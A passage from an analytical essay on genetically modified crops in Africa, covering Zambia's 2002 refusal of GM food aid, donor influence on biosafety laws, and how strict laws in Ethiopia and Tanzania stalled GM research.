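By early November Zambia had turned away 76,000 tonnes of maize, including 19,000 already stored in the country. GAO calculated that this maize would have fed 1.5 million people for three months and was considerably more than the country's cereal shortfall for July to December. In a survey covering August to December, 58 per cent of Zambian households reported going without food for an entire day.

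Zambia did receive other food aid. The United States sent sorghum and bulgur wheat, though it had limited quantities of both, and WFP later brought in a large consignment of non-GM food, according to GMWatch's *GM free food aid to Zambia*. By the end of March 2003, aid and commercial imports had more than covered Zambia's estimated cereal gap for the year. But most of the imported maize went to towns, and people in fewer than a tenth of the 48 villages surveyed said maize was readily available.

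There was no large-scale famine. Surveys in selected districts of Zambia, Malawi, Mozambique and Swaziland around the turn of the year mostly found acute malnutrition in 2 to 8 per cent of young children, below the 10 to 15 per cent that would indicate a severe food crisis. USAID told GAO that the effect on food aid deliveries was "not catastrophic", because only one country had refused outright and the maize could go elsewhere.

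It is hard to isolate the effect of GM policy by comparing deliveries across countries. Between July and December, WFP distributed 87 per cent of its planned cereals in Malawi and 76 per cent in Swaziland, but less than 40 per cent in each of the other four countries. USAID officials partly credited looser GM rules in Malawi and Swaziland. Yet Lesotho, which barely enforced its milling rule, was among the four countries below 40 per cent. Late donations and broken railways also delayed food across the region. The refusal probably made the shortage worse for some rural Zambians, but these figures are not enough to determine how much worse, or whether anyone died because of it.

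Despite that uncertainty, the American ambassador to WFP publicly called the refusal a crime against humanity. A WFP spokeswoman, by contrast, said that every government had the right to refuse food aid, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Zambia’s resounding ‘no’ to GM maize* (2002).

### The American case against Europe

In May 2003 the United States challenged Europe's halt on new GM approvals at the WTO and used the food crisis to justify the case. Robert Zoellick, the US trade representative, said the halt had led famine-stricken countries to refuse food because of "fabricated fears". President George W. Bush said it had caused many African nations to avoid investing in GM crops because they expected to lose European markets. The European Commission replied that food aid should meet urgent needs, and that the United States was using it to promote GM food and find outlets for surplus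 grain. The Commission said Europe bought emergency food within the affected region where possible.

The timing weakens the American argument about Zambia, which had an official assurance on trade two months before its final refusal. On 28 August 2002, the Commission's delegation in Zambia stated that growing GM maize would not affect a country's other farm exports to Europe. It added that European scientists had found no evidence of harm from the GM maize varieties they had assessed. American officials complained that Europe had spoken too late and too weakly, and Zerbe notes that Europe would not declare GM food safe in general. The Commission also could not promise how private buyers would behave.

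The WTO panel ruled largely against Europe in 2006. It found that the EU had operated an undeclared moratorium from 1999 to 2003, causing "undue delay" in approvals, and that six member states had banned approved products without an adequate risk assessment. The panel did not decide whether GM food was safe. It also did not test the claim about African governments, since the American complaint concerned sales to Europe.

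### How much trade was at risk?

Paarlberg (2006), in *Are genetically modified (GM) crops a commercial risk for Africa?*, tried to measure the danger for 16 countries by listing every export that a nervous buyer might consider "possibly GM". The list covered foods that farmers somewhere grew commercially in GM form, such as maize, soybean and potato. It also included live animals, meat and dairy products, since the animals might have eaten GM feed, and honey, since bees might have visited GM plants. It excluded cotton fibre because even the most sensitive European importers accepted it.

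UN trade data for 2003 then gave the value and destinations of these exports. The last column of the table assumes the worst case, in which a country approves GM crops and every buyer in Europe, Asia and the Arab world stops buying everything on the list.

| Country | Farm exports, US$ million | "Possibly GM" share | Share at risk outside non-Arab Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zambia | 119 | 4% | 0% |
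| Kenya | 1,291 | 1% | 0% |
| Uganda | 116 | 7% | 0% |
| Zimbabwe | 721 | 9% | 1% |
| Namibia | 226 | 39% | 0% |
| Egypt | 938 | 9% | 9% |
| Sudan | 389 | 38% | 38% |

Zambia's exposure in Europe was about US$200,000 a year. Sudan's apparently large exposure consisted almost entirely of live sheep and camels sold to Arab countries, and these animals were unlikely to have eaten maize or soybean. Only Egypt faced a substantial risk, mostly in potatoes and dairy products. Zerbe emphasises that the region sent many farm goods to Europe, but the most valuable were crops such as coffee, tea and sugar, which had no commercial GM version.

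The amount of trade a country actually had at risk is also a poor predictor of what its government did. Egypt had the most to lose but approved Bt maize in 2008, while Zambia has never approved a GM crop despite having almost no trade at risk.

The calculation has weaknesses. It leaves out green beans because no GM version exists, yet Zambian traders feared for their bean exports. Their fear was plausible, since Gruère and Sengupta report requests for GM-free certificates for Kenyan tea, although GM tea does not exist either. Namibia's figure is also odd because it implies almost no beef sales to Europe, while Gruère and Sengupta describe a national meat board with ties to European supermarkets. The calculation also uses exports from a single year, so it misses any market that a country hopes to build, such as one for organic food.

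Critics have also raised Paarlberg's links to industry. An opinion article published by Common Dreams (2010) pointed to his seat on a biotechnology advisory council at Monsanto, then the leading GM seed company. That is a good reason to check his assumptions, but the trade figures are public.

### How fear works without losses

Gruère and Sengupta, of the International Food Policy Research Institute, studied how European preferences might influence African officials. They found 29 cases in 21 countries, nine of them African, in which private buyers' GM-free standards had reportedly affected biosafety decisions. By 2005, according to a Greenpeace count that they cite, 27 of Europe's top 30 food retailers had a policy against GM ingredients. The retailers set terms for their suppliers and seldom lobbied African governments themselves. Local traders, often alongside organic growers and campaign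 groups, took concerns about those terms to officials.

In Namibia, the meat board pushed for a ban on GM maize from South Africa to protect beef sales in Europe, even though farmers could have kept GM feed separate. In Egypt, officials declined to approve a GM potato because they feared losing sales to Greece and other European countries, although Egypt exported a different variety. Gruère and Sengupta trace such decisions to two mistaken beliefs: that nobody can keep GM and conventional crops apart, and that Europe or Japan is the only market. Traders were also reluctant to question a buyer's demands, and officials often knew less than traders about the rules abroad.

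Many of these fears have been described as irrational, which is fair for a country as a whole but less so for an exporter. A company that sells vegetables to one British supermarket could lose its main contract if the buyer became worried about GM crops, and it would gain nothing from a better maize seed. The farmers who might gain are scattered, and may never learn what they missed. A ban also prevents a country from finding out whether its customers would have left if it had allowed GM crops.

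A few refusals helped sustain the fear of losing export markets. American maize sales to the EU fell from US$305 million in 1995 to US$2 million in 2001, and a private importer once turned away Namibian beef because the cattle had eaten GM maize. European demand therefore influenced African policy, mostly through private contracts and expectations, but the direct cost of losing European sales was too small to explain the bans.

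### Whose interests did the food aid serve?

Zerbe argues instead that American food aid in 2002 had little to do with famine. On this account, the United States wanted to dispose of maize that Europe would no longer buy, open African markets to GM seed and isolate Europe in the trade dispute. African governments had sound reasons to resist, because their farmers could not compete with subsidised American and European crops but might earn a premium for non-GM and organic food.

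The evidence for these motives is uneven. Zerbe concedes that the aid used only a small part of the American surplus. The United States had also given most of its food aid in kind for nearly fifty years, since long before GM maize existed, so sending grain instead of cash does not show a plan to spread GM crops. The refusal to mill is stronger evidence, because officials admitted that they were partly protecting the reputation of unmilled maize.

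Zerbe argues more convincingly that Africans did not have to choose between GM maize and starvation. Kenya, Tanzania, South Africa and Uganda together held more than 1.6 million tonnes of maize. Some of South Africa's maize was GM, but WFP bought nearly 400,000 tonnes of food within the region by April 2003. Cash donations would have given WFP more choice, and food bought in the region could arrive in one to three months, compared with three to five for most in-kind donations.

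Clapp (2005) notes in *The Political Economy of Food Aid in an Era of Agricultural Biotechnology* that scholars in the 1990s had largely concluded that reforms had taken the politics out of food aid. Countries rarely reject food aid, and donors rarely blame one another for hunger, yet both happened in 2002. Clapp attributes this to the scientific dispute over GM safety and to the economic interests tied to GM crops. This explanation fits the evidence better than one in which either Washington or Brussels controlled events, because six governments facing the same donor and the same European market chose terms ranging from no conditions to complete refusal.

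### Non-GM maize as a selling point in 2026

Most of the "possibly GM" exports in Paarlberg's data went to other African countries, including 95 per cent of Zambia's. A government that approved GM maize therefore had more reason to worry about its neighbours' import rules than about European shoppers. Those rules still affect the maize trade. In *Drought-hit Kenya should lift ban on GMO maize imports*, Sihlobo (2026) argues that Kenya's restrictions may keep out South African maize despite a severe shortage.

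Zambia grows no GM maize and has grain to sell. Its state Food Reserve Agency had bought more than a million tonnes of the 2026 crop by the end of August (Mwansa, 2026, *FRA buys 1 million tonnes of maize*). Three weeks later, the agency said that several countries wanted to buy Zambian maize (Chanda, 2026, *More eye Zambian maize*). A harvest that large would attract buyers even if it were GM, so their interest does not prove that non-GM grain earns a premium. But Zambian sellers face less competition from South Africa in neighbouring countries that bar GM maize, and they would lose that protection if those countries changed their rules.

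## Did donors, companies and campaigners write the biosafety laws?

When American maize arrived in southern Africa in 2002, most African governments had no biosafety law to judge it by. A year later, Masood reported for SciDev.Net that only two African countries, South Africa and Zimbabwe, had working legislation. Many others planned to pass laws, and foreign donors were offering to help but disagreed about how strict the laws should be.

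A donor can shape a law without writing it, by giving ministries a model text to copy, paying the staff who adapt it, or training the officials who will apply it. It can also fund field trials, which leave a country with scientists and farmers who want a legal way to bring the crops to market. Supporters of strict rules relied mainly on model texts and training, while supporters of GM crops also funded the crops themselves.

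### The African Union's model law

The African Model Law on Safety in Biotechnology, a template for national statutes, dates from 1999. African heads of state endorsed it at their 2003 summit in Maputo. The Model Law goes further than the Cartagena Protocol and recommends that governments require permission for every GM product, including processed food, animal feed and medicines. Its preamble, reproduced in Ritimo's *African model law on safety in biotechnology*, refers to GM food that reaches Africa "through aid or trade".

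In 2003 the German government planned to spend €2 million over three years on spreading the model law. The money would support a biosafety office in the African Union's secretariat in Addis Ababa, staffed by lawyers and scientists mostly from African countries. They would try to persuade governments to pass laws based on the model law, and train scientists, customs officers, police and judges. The African Union also asked Germany for a testing laboratory in Addis Ababa and four more in other capitals.

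The text was four years older than this grant, so the grant cannot explain its content. Tewolde Egziabher, who ran Ethiopia's Environmental Protection Authority, was the architect of the joint proposal. He told Masood that African governments would also be pressed to accept a rival American project, but that the African Union's members had endorsed only the German-funded one. The policy had African sponsors before Germany offered to promote it, though foreign advisers may have helped draft the original text.

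Endorsing a template like the Model Law committed governments to very little. In 2015, Tanzania dropped strict liability, a feature of the Model Law, and Ethiopia relaxed its own biosafety statute. IAASTD's *Agriculture at a Crossroads* (2009), an international assessment of agricultural science, noted that critics thought the Model Law could not be implemented as written.

The African Union also became less cautious. According to ISAAA's *African Governments to Increase Cooperation on Biotech*, experts at a meeting the Union convened agreed that biotechnology had a key role in African farming and that the Model Law needed review. By 2021 the Union was developing guidelines for the use of GM crops across the continent. Frances Davies, a Zambian campaigner, called this "corporate infiltration of African agriculture" in Genetic Literacy Project's *While Africa seeks to harmonize crop biotechnology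 regulations, activists ‘corporate infiltration’ narrative*.

Campaigners also had foreign allies. In 2009 the African Centre for Biosafety, a South African group, published a critical briefing on the African Union's plans. The Third World Network, based in Malaysia, circulated it (GMWatch, *New briefing*, 2009). The African Union's biosafety unit wrote to object, and the group published a reply. Slow Food Uganda belongs to a movement that began in Italy. These links show that campaigners shared arguments and publicity across borders, but not how much money changed hands or whether foreigners supplied the campaigners' convictions. An American grant likewise doesn't show that a Ugandan plant breeder is insincere.

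### What the UN programme paid for

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) ran a much larger scheme with money from the Global Environment Facility (GEF), which funds work under environmental treaties. The trade site Just Food reported a budget of US$38.4 million at the launch. The project's manager, Christopher Briggs, said it would help countries know what to do when they imported GM food, and that this would mean small changes to many laws.

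The GEF Evaluation Office's *Evaluation of GEF Support for Biosafety* (2006) describes how governments used the money to draft biosafety laws. Governments received about US$145,000 each on average and added roughly half as much of their own. Each appointed a full-time coordinator and a committee mostly of ministry officials, with a few members from universities, industry or consumer and farmer associations. Campaign groups rarely had a seat. UNEP supplied a written toolkit and held 16 workshops for more than 800 participants. The plan allowed 18 months, with six for surveys of existing law and research, six for analysis, and six for drafting a policy, legal texts and guidelines on risk. The projects in Africa took 32 months on average.

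The evaluators reviewed 38 of the resulting frameworks, and all of those projects had produced at least some draft legislation. The new framework laws all provided for a full scientific advisory committee and new institutions, whether or not the country had the scientists to staff them, which suggests that governments were copying a common design. But the drafts differed in other ways. Ten of 14 African frameworks had a simpler procedure for GM grain meant for food, feed or processing.

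UNEP could hardly have dictated every clause, because one coordinator was responsible for 39 countries and the team had little legal expertise. Governments with experience of GM crops could fit the support into their own systems. Those without that experience needed more specific legal advice than they got, and probably relied on the toolkit most.

Critics accused the programme of bias both for and against the biotechnology industry. The evaluators found it neutral and consistent with the Protocol. They reported to the fund that had paid for the programme, but their two leaders had different backgrounds, one coming from Agbios, a biotechnology consultancy, and the other from IUCN, the international conservation union.

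Even a neutral programme could change the outcome, because a biosafety law lets a government approve a crop as well as refuse it. The evaluators described its purpose as creating a "commercially valuable permit system". Such a law could appeal both to seed companies seeking permits and to campaigners who want governments to be able to withhold them.

Donors and governments put about US$157 million into biosafety projects in developing and former communist countries between 1999 and 2005. The GEF and governments taking part in its projects provided about 55 per cent, and about 16 other agencies provided the rest, with little coordination. Within governments, ministries often fought over who would control the new biosafety system.

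### American grants and donated genes

Tewolde was worried about a rival project, the Program for Biosafety Systems, for which the US Agency for International Development (USAID) budgeted nearly US$15 million over five years. Members of CGIAR, an international network of agricultural research centres, led the project and trained and advised regulators. Masood described their approach to risk as more conventional than the Model Law's. The American budget was several times the German one, but it also covered developing countries outside Africa, so the difference in spending on African regulators was smaller than the difference between the two budgets.

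American donors also paid for the crops themselves. The African Agricultural Technology Foundation (AATF), the Nairobi non-profit behind Nigeria's Bt cowpea, obtains technology from companies and brings it to African breeders. The Gates Foundation and USAID supported its best-known maize, TELA, according to Milling MEA's *Biotech Tela maize gaining public attention in Rwanda*. Monsanto, which Bayer later bought, donated the genes free of royalties. This removes the technology fee, one of the main objections to GM seed. The company gives up little income, since most smallholders could not have paid the fee, and it may benefit later because regulators have already assessed its genes.

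Some of the organisations that develop GM crops also work on the rules for them. Iowa State University's Seed Science Center credits the African Agricultural Technology Foundation (AATF) with both deploying GM crops and harmonising seed policies across Africa. The African Biosafety Network of Expertise advises regulators under NEPAD, the African Union's development agency. Michigan State University led USAID's project to develop a GM potato, and its staff helped edit and publish a biosafety book for NEPAD. Few institutions have people who understand both the science and the regulation, so some overlap is hard to avoid. But officials who learn risk assessment from a crop's developers may also adopt the developers' view of which questions are settled.

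Promoters of GM crops also try to influence journalists and politicians. ISAAA AfriCenter's *Above and Beyond* (2025), the annual report of ISAAA's Nairobi office, describes training county leaders and editors to detect misinformation, giving awards to journalists, and taking African regulators to a biosafety conference in Belgium. The report attributes most resistance to the crops to misinformation, a term that fits false claims about poisoning but not disagreements over who should own seed.

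The table lists some of the sums donors announced. The cassava figure comes from *The Impact of Policy Shifts on Farmers and Global Food Security*, a fundraising appeal by the Danforth Center, an American plant-science institute. The potato figure comes from the International Potato Center.

| Programme | Funder | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| African Union biosafety office | Germany | €2 million over three years (planned) | Spread the Model Law |
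| National biosafety frameworks | GEF | US$26.1 million for up to 100 countries | Draft laws and procedures |
| Program for Biosafety Systems | USAID | Nearly US$15 million over five years | Train and advise regulators |
| Virus-resistant cassava | USAID | US$8 million from 2020 | Develop a crop for five African territories |
| Blight-resistant potato | USAID | US$13 million over five years | Develop a crop for Kenya, Nigeria and two Asian countries |
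| Rwanda Agricultural Biotechnology Programme | Gates Foundation | US$9.9 million over five years | Test and release three crops |

### Uganda: many trials, two bills and no law

Uganda received almost every kind of help that donors offered. It took part in the GEF's pilot phase, which began in 1997. UNEP then gave Uganda and seven other countries between US$500,000 and US$1 million each to put a biosafety framework into practice. Ugandan officials went on a biotechnology study tour of South Africa in March 2007. The first field trial began that year, and the government adopted a national biotechnology policy in 2008. Public research institutes later worked on GM maize, bananas, rice and cassava.

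Schnurr and Gore (2015), in *Getting to ‘Yes’*, argue that Uganda built its early institutions and procedures with eventual endorsement of GM crops in mind, and that later policy and legislation followed from them. Trials can easily have this effect, because a committee that approves one gains experience and a reason to approve the next, and the scientists who run it gain a crop they want to release. Campaigners had no research programme of their own to answer those scientists with. By the time a biotechnology bill appeared in 2012, the main thing Uganda lacked was a legal way to give farmers the seed.

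Both camps then took their case to politicians through the press. For *Media as mediators in a science-based issue* (2023), Lukanda, Namusoga-Kaale and Claassen analysed 317 articles published in two Ugandan dailies between 2012 and 2015, and interviewed scientists, activists, journalists and members of the parliamentary committee on science. Scientists and activists each told politicians that their own position was the one in the public interest. The resulting coverage often left readers less certain about GM crops. In 2015 the ruling party resolved to support the bill.

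Uganda's parliament passed the biosafety bill in October 2017, but President Yoweri Museveni sent it back that December. According to the Kenyan magazine The Elephant, Museveni wanted a gene bank to preserve indigenous crops, clear rules on who would own the patents, compulsory labels, and measures to keep GM crops away from indigenous seed. He also asked for penalties for breaking the law and an explicit ban on human genetic engineering.

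The second version, renamed the Genetic Engineering Regulatory Act, would have made patent-holders and importers strictly liable, without proof of fault. In 2019 Museveni refused to sign it too, saying that Parliament had not dealt with the earlier objections.

The liability clause could have hurt Ugandan scientists more than foreign companies. A public institute that held the patent on a GM banana would owe compensation for any harm, and might be unable to pay. The article in *The Elephant*, which is hostile to the bill, predicts that foreign investors would ask the government to shield them from claims before investing. If the government agreed, the clause would mainly burden local developers.

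The same article opposes introducing GM crops one at a time while the rules are still being developed. If Uganda admitted a company and later banned part of its business, the company could seek compensation through international arbitration. This is a reason to settle the main rules before the first approval, though the company's claim would depend on the investment treaties Uganda had signed and what the permit promised.

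Schnurr and Gore's argument explains how Uganda got its trials and its bill, but not why President Museveni twice refused to sign the bill. About twenty years of outside support had not given donors control over that decision, and there is little sign that campaigners had control either. Museveni shared the campaigners' demand for labels, but he also wanted Ugandans to do more genetic research, which opponents of GM crops would not usually ask for.

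*The Elephant* published the article with support from the Route to Food Initiative, a programme of Germany's Heinrich Böll Foundation, which is close to the country's Green party. Foreign money therefore reached both sides of the Ugandan debate.

### Who chooses the problem, and who chooses the solution?

African scientists who work on these projects deny that they are carrying out a foreign plan. AATF's director, Canisius Kanangire, defended the Rwandan programme to The New Times by saying that it addresses problems in the country's priority crops. The choice of crops supports this. Seed companies had not invested in GM cassava in 2001, and brown streak disease, which ruins the roots, matters far more to African farmers than to American ones. A programme designed only to sell Monsanto's existing products would have had no reason to work on cassava.

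A breeder may decide that cassava disease is the most urgent problem, but a donor that funds genetic engineering has already chosen the method. *The Elephant* asks why donors who want to end hunger don't begin with irrigation, which reaches only about 1 per cent of Uganda's potentially irrigable land. Supporters of genetic engineering can reply that irrigation does not cure a virus, and that a government can do both. Still, researchers who need grants will tend to propose projects that donors will fund.

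Critics make a similar argument about Ghana, where the GEF paid to put the national biosafety framework into practice (Risoli 2018, *Implementation of National Biosafety Framework for Ghana*). In *Seeds of Contestation*, a doctoral thesis based partly on fieldwork in northern Ghana, Ignatova (2015) examines whose expertise and model of development the new farm programmes advance, and what part lawyers, scientists and agribusiness play in them. The criticism is that people who already favour GM crops get the money, training and contacts to act on their views, while people who favour other approaches get less. It doesn't depend on bribery or on officials acting against their beliefs.

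### When USAID closed

The American government ended most USAID projects in early 2025 and announced in March that it would dissolve the agency. The cuts show which crop projects could continue without USAID's money, but they are a poor test of who wrote the biosafety laws, because governments had passed nearly all of them by 2015.

The cassava project lost its funding on 25 February. The Danforth Center, which led it, reported a shortfall of US$2.1 million and said work would stop in three countries and shrink in Kenya and Rwanda. It estimated that tens of thousands of Kenyan farming families would not get the disease-resistant plants planned for 2026 and 2027. The estimate appeared in an appeal for donations, so the centre had a reason to emphasise the damage. But the project clearly depended on its main donor, since losing that funding meant closing in three of its five countries.

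Michigan State University lost more than US$20 million across all its USAID programmes, including the potato partnership. The partnership's leader, David Douches, said in MSUToday's *MSU experts on defunded global partnership responsible for bolstering potato production* (2025) that the work could continue in the United States but had stalled elsewhere. Ethiopian researchers had already lost funding for their potato project when the US government suspended non-humanitarian aid to the country, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *USAID’s funding freeze on blight-resistant GM potato research in Ethiopia* (2024).

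In Kenya, the potato team was about to submit its application to regulators when its funding was frozen. 2Blades, a non-profit that develops disease-resistant crops, recounts in *Embracing the Challenge of Rough Seas* that it agreed to pay the fees, which it called small. A project with years of trials ahead would have cost more to rescue.

Advocacy continued as well. In August 2025 ISAAA AfriCenter held a conference for 150 delegates from 21 countries in Lusaka, the capital of Zambia.

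The closure therefore shows that some projects depended heavily on USAID, but not what would happen if all outside money disappeared, because the Gates Foundation was still paying and 2Blades is a foreign organisation with commercial links to Bayer and Corteva.

### Rwanda's programme since 2024

Rwanda passed its biosafety law in 2024 and launched a programme for GM cassava, maize and potato that October. AATF receives and manages the programme's Gates grant, and the partners include Bayer, the Danforth Center and Michigan State University. The Rwanda Agriculture and Animal Resources Development Board, a state research body, says it oversees the programme's work in the country, along with "regulatory processes, and advocacy efforts" (RAB, 2024).

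These roles can overlap closely in a single official. Athanase Nduwumuremyi coordinates both RAB's work on roots and tubers, which include cassava and potato, and the Rwandan branch of the Open Forum on Agricultural Biotechnology, which operates under RAB. In June 2026, allAfrica reported that Nduwumuremyi expected the new varieties to be registered within months and said RAB was already multiplying the seed. Starting early is practical because it takes time to produce enough planting material for farmers, but it also means that a refusal would waste public work and disappoint people expecting the seed.

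The Rwanda Inspectorate, Competition and Consumer Protection Authority, a separate agency from RAB, decides on registration. This separation matters more than usual in Rwanda because the developers are also helping to build regulatory capacity. RNA News' *Rwanda welcomes American Danforth Center to the Rwanda Food Innovation Partnership* (2026) describes a partnership in which the Danforth Center, whose scientists worked with RAB on the GM cassava, will support Rwandan regulators as well as researchers and companies. The center has also joined a separate five-year, US$15 million project, with Gates support, to help Rwanda develop, regulate and deploy improved crops.

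The Rwandan government presents this as its own strategy. Telesphore Ndabamenye, who headed RAB when the biotechnology programme began and is now agriculture minister, said in November 2026 that the country was building its food industry "deliberately and in partnership". Rwandan officials would have good reason to want a potato that resists late blight even if no foundation were paying for it. Therese Uzamukunda, a potato farmer, told *The New Times* that the disease can reduce a harvest of 5,000 kilograms to 500 unless farmers spray heavily. A resistant potato could save much of that crop and the cost of the fungicide. But Rwanda also needs regulators who can question the trial data, and much of its help with regulation comes from organisations that want the crops approved.

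## What happened where the law asked more than the regulator could do?

Many African governments adopted demanding biosafety laws before they had the scientists, inspectors and laboratories to apply them. In Ethiopia and Tanzania, the conditions were so hard to meet that research stopped for years, although neither law banned GM crops. Elsewhere, seed reached farmers without the regulator's approval.

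### Ethiopia: a permit that needed a foreign official's guarantee

Ethiopia's first biosafety law took effect on 9 September 2009. It required anyone making or using a modified organism, even for teaching, to get written consent from the Environmental Protection Authority first, according to UNEP's summary, *Biosafety Proclamation (No.655/2009)* (2009). The Cartagena Protocol requires advance informed agreement only for organisms meant for release into the environment, but Ethiopia extended the requirement to experiments in closed laboratories.

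Some of the conditions were beyond any applicant's control. *Toward a workable biosafety system for regulating genetically modified organisms in Ethiopia* (Abraham, 2013) describes a rule that the head of the exporting country's biosafety authority must take full responsibility for the information supplied about an organism. A foreign official would gain nothing by guaranteeing a private company's data, and an Ethiopian institute could not compel one to do it. Extra staff at the Ethiopian authority would not have helped, because the guarantee had to come from abroad. The law also required insurance, labelling, monitoring and a socio-economic assessment, even for contained research. Companies that owned Bt cotton, which was in high demand in Ethiopia, declined to work with the country.

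Ethiopia's biosafety law hurt research within months. In February 2010, *Scientists, Donors Blast Ethiopia's Bio Safety Law* (Heinlein, 2010) reported from a government forum on it. Tilaye Feyisa, a plant biotechnologist at Addis Ababa University, said that foreign grants for GM research had dried up and that even an unintentional breach could bring one to three years in prison. The law also threatened food aid. About 30,000 tonnes of American corn-soy blend and vegetable oil were on their way under a temporary waiver due to expire that month.

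The drafters may have wanted this result. Abraham thinks the drafting was biased towards perceived environmental risks, and Ipinyomi and colleagues report a concern that GM crops would damage Ethiopia's reputation as a supplier of organic coffee, spices and oilseeds. Abera Deresa, a minister of state for agriculture, defended the law at the forum by saying that scientists were divided and that the government had to protect the public until they did more to prove the crops safe. But the law was stopping Ethiopian scientists from doing that work. A refusal after an assessment would at least have given the government reasons it could later revisit, but a regulator gains no experience when nobody can apply.

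### The 2015 amendment

Parliament changed the procedure in August 2015. The Federal Negarit Gazette's *Biosafety (Amendment) Proclamation No. 896/2015* (2015) created a "special permit" for teaching and research up to the field trial stage. The ministry must issue the permit if the applicant is qualified, has suitable facilities, follows procedures that keep risk insignificant, and does not intend to release the organism. The foreign exporter now signs a statement identifying the organism, so a research application no longer depends on a foreign government's guarantee. Farmers still cannot grow a genetically modified crop unless the ministry separately consents to its release.

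The amendment also limited research permits to five years and consents for commercial release to ten. It gave a rejected applicant 45 days to complain to a grievance committee, which must report to the minister within five working days. The applicant can then appeal to the Federal High Court on a point of law.

The government still had to write the detailed rules. UNEP lists a 2017 regulation setting up an advisory committee and a January 2018 directive on what an application for release must contain. Ethiopia approved Bt cotton later that year. The new procedure made this possible, but the government also had to want the crop, and *Commercial Release of Genetically Modified Crops in Africa* attributes the speed of the approval to the government's plans for cotton as a base for industry and jobs.

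Hunduma (2020), in *Ethiopia's acceptance of GMOs turns decades of pan-African environmental leadership*, argues that the amendment loosened safeguards against real risks, with little public debate. Outsiders who favoured a more workable law took part in the revision, which NEPAD's *Visit to Bt Cotton Confined Field Trials in Ethiopia* credits partly to its own biosafety network's work with Ethiopian partners. But the 2009 law had not been widely debated either. Parliament passed it on the last day before its summer recess, and one scientist told the forum that members had no idea of the law's consequences.

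### Tanzania: full liability for a fenced plot

Tanzania's rules put more of the burden on the applicant. The *Environmental Management (Biosafety) Regulations, 2009* made anyone who received an approval strictly liable for any damage and required them to buy insurance against it. A public institute testing maize in a fenced plot therefore faced the same kind of liability as a company selling seed across the country. Before any release, the applicant also had to pay for a study of the crop's ethical implications and its effects on health, export earnings and farming systems. The government could later revoke the approval without paying compensation.

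The regulations allowed approval where there was "firm and sufficient evidence" that the organism posed no risk, a standard no set of trials could fully meet. The regulations also placed heavy demands on the state. Each ministry dealing with GM organisms needed its own competent authority and inspectors. For contentious cases, the environment ministry could appoint an expert panel that was supposed to cover, as far as possible, 18 fields, including entomology, marine biology and atmospheric physics.

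Researchers in Tanzania practised with mock trials from 2009, but the government did not grant a permit for GM maize in August 2010. ISAAA's *Strict Biosafety Law Stalls GM Maize Trials in Tanzania* (2011) reports that Alois Kullaya, who coordinated the maize project there, blamed the strict law. In February 2015 the government exempted researchers from strict liability, and they planted the country's first GM field trial on 5 October 2016, according to ISAAA AfriCenter.

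The exemption was narrower than a general move to fault-based liability, because Tanzania's *Environmental Management (Biosafety) (Amendment) Regulations, 2015* kept strict liability for anyone who releases or sells a GM organism. According to APCTT, Kullaya said the law would have to change again before farmers could grow the maize. A trial could therefore succeed and still leave a company with no acceptable way to sell the seed.

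The trials then met political opposition. The Citizen reported in *Shock as government bans GMO trials* that the agriculture ministry ordered the state's agricultural research institute in 2018 to stop all GM trials and destroy what remained of them. The ministry objected that the institute had shown results to visitors, including a parliamentary committee, before the government had approved any use of GM products. A researcher later denied there had been a ban and called the order a miscommunication, according to the African Centre for Biodiversity, which opposes GM crops.

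Maize and cassava trials were under way by January 2021, but a new agriculture minister, Adolf Mkenda, cancelled them. IPP Media's *Tanzania Ministry cancels GMO seed trials* (2021) reports that he did so to protect local seed and genetic resources. Mkenda also feared that farmers would come to depend on a few foreign companies. He ordered that all imported seed be screened at a single laboratory at Mikocheni, in Dar es Salaam, at the same institute where the cassava trial had been running.

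A lack of regulatory capacity did not cause these two orders. The 2009 regulations put the environment ministry in charge of approvals, yet the agriculture ministry stopped the work. *On Trial* (Bailey, Willoughby and Grzywacz, 2014), a study for the London think tank Chatham House, offers a political explanation for similar delays across Africa. It argues that endless field trials create a "convenient deadlock", in which supporters can point to crops in development while opponents are satisfied that no crop reaches farmers. This fits Tanzania only in part, because its ministers twice halted the trials.

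| Stage | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia amends its unworkable law | September 2009 to August 2015 | Almost six years |
| Ethiopia approves Bt cotton after the amendment | August 2015 to 2018 | About three years |
| Tanzania allows a maize trial | 2010 to 2015 | About five years |
| Tanzania orders its trials destroyed after the first planting | October 2016 to 2018 | About two years |

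In a report published by CropLife International, an industry association, Bailey and colleagues estimate that approving and registering a GM variety takes about five years in total. Tanzania took that long just to allow a trial. A conventional variety usually takes one or two years to register. Bailey and colleagues add that only large corporations can afford to get a GM variety approved. Strict rules may therefore protect the companies that opponents of GM crops distrust most, because public institutes with similar crops cannot pay for approval.

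Tanzania still admits GM products only with a permit, according to the US Department of Agriculture's *FAIRS Country Report Annual* (Mtaki, 2026). The liability rule also affects research outside farming. The Ifakara Health Institute, a Tanzanian research centre, describes a meeting on whether to revise the rule for field trials of gene drives, which spread an inserted gene through a wild population.

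### Which rules make a law unworkable?

According to NEPAD, unworkable biosafety laws often cover processed products that are no longer alive, include socio-economic and ethical questions in the risk assessment, and combine strict liability with prohibitive penalties. Tanzania's 2009 regulations seem to fit this description, since they covered processed products, required ethical and socio-economic studies, and imposed strict liability.

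But South Africa also weighs socio-economic effects, and it has approved 34 GM events. A demanding requirement need not block approval if officials know who must meet it and what would satisfy it. Ghana's environment minister, Zanetor Agyeman-Rawlings, made a similar point in October 2026, saying that investors will accept strict requirements but may be put off if they don't know which institution to deal with or how long approval will take (allAfrica, *Ghana*, 2026). Ethiopia's requirement for a guarantee from a foreign official was different, because the guarantee could not have been obtained however clear the rules were.

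### Seed that went around the regulator

Seed is easy to copy and carry, so a law that blocks applications may not keep a crop out. The African Biosafety Network of Expertise's *Adoption Processes and Regulatory Challenges for Genetically Modified Crops in Developing Countries* (2013) examined the 11 countries that grew more than a million hectares of GM crops in 2012. Only five had adopted the crops in an orderly way, under their own rules. In the other six, none of which was in Africa, farmers or seed dealers had used GM seed before approval, or dealers had sold unapproved varieties alongside approved ones.

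| Country | What happened |
|---|---|
| China | Approved Bt cotton in 1997; illegal varieties later outnumbered legal ones |
| India | A company's illegal Bt cotton covered about 11,000 hectares in 2001; approval came in 2002 |
| Pakistan | Illegal Bt cotton reached farmers in 2002; approval came in 2010 |
| Brazil | Farmers planted soybean smuggled from Argentina; approval came in 2003 |
| Bolivia | Soybean arrived through family networks in the late 1990s; approval came in 2005 |
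| Paraguay | About 80 per cent of soybean was GM when the government allowed it in 2004 |

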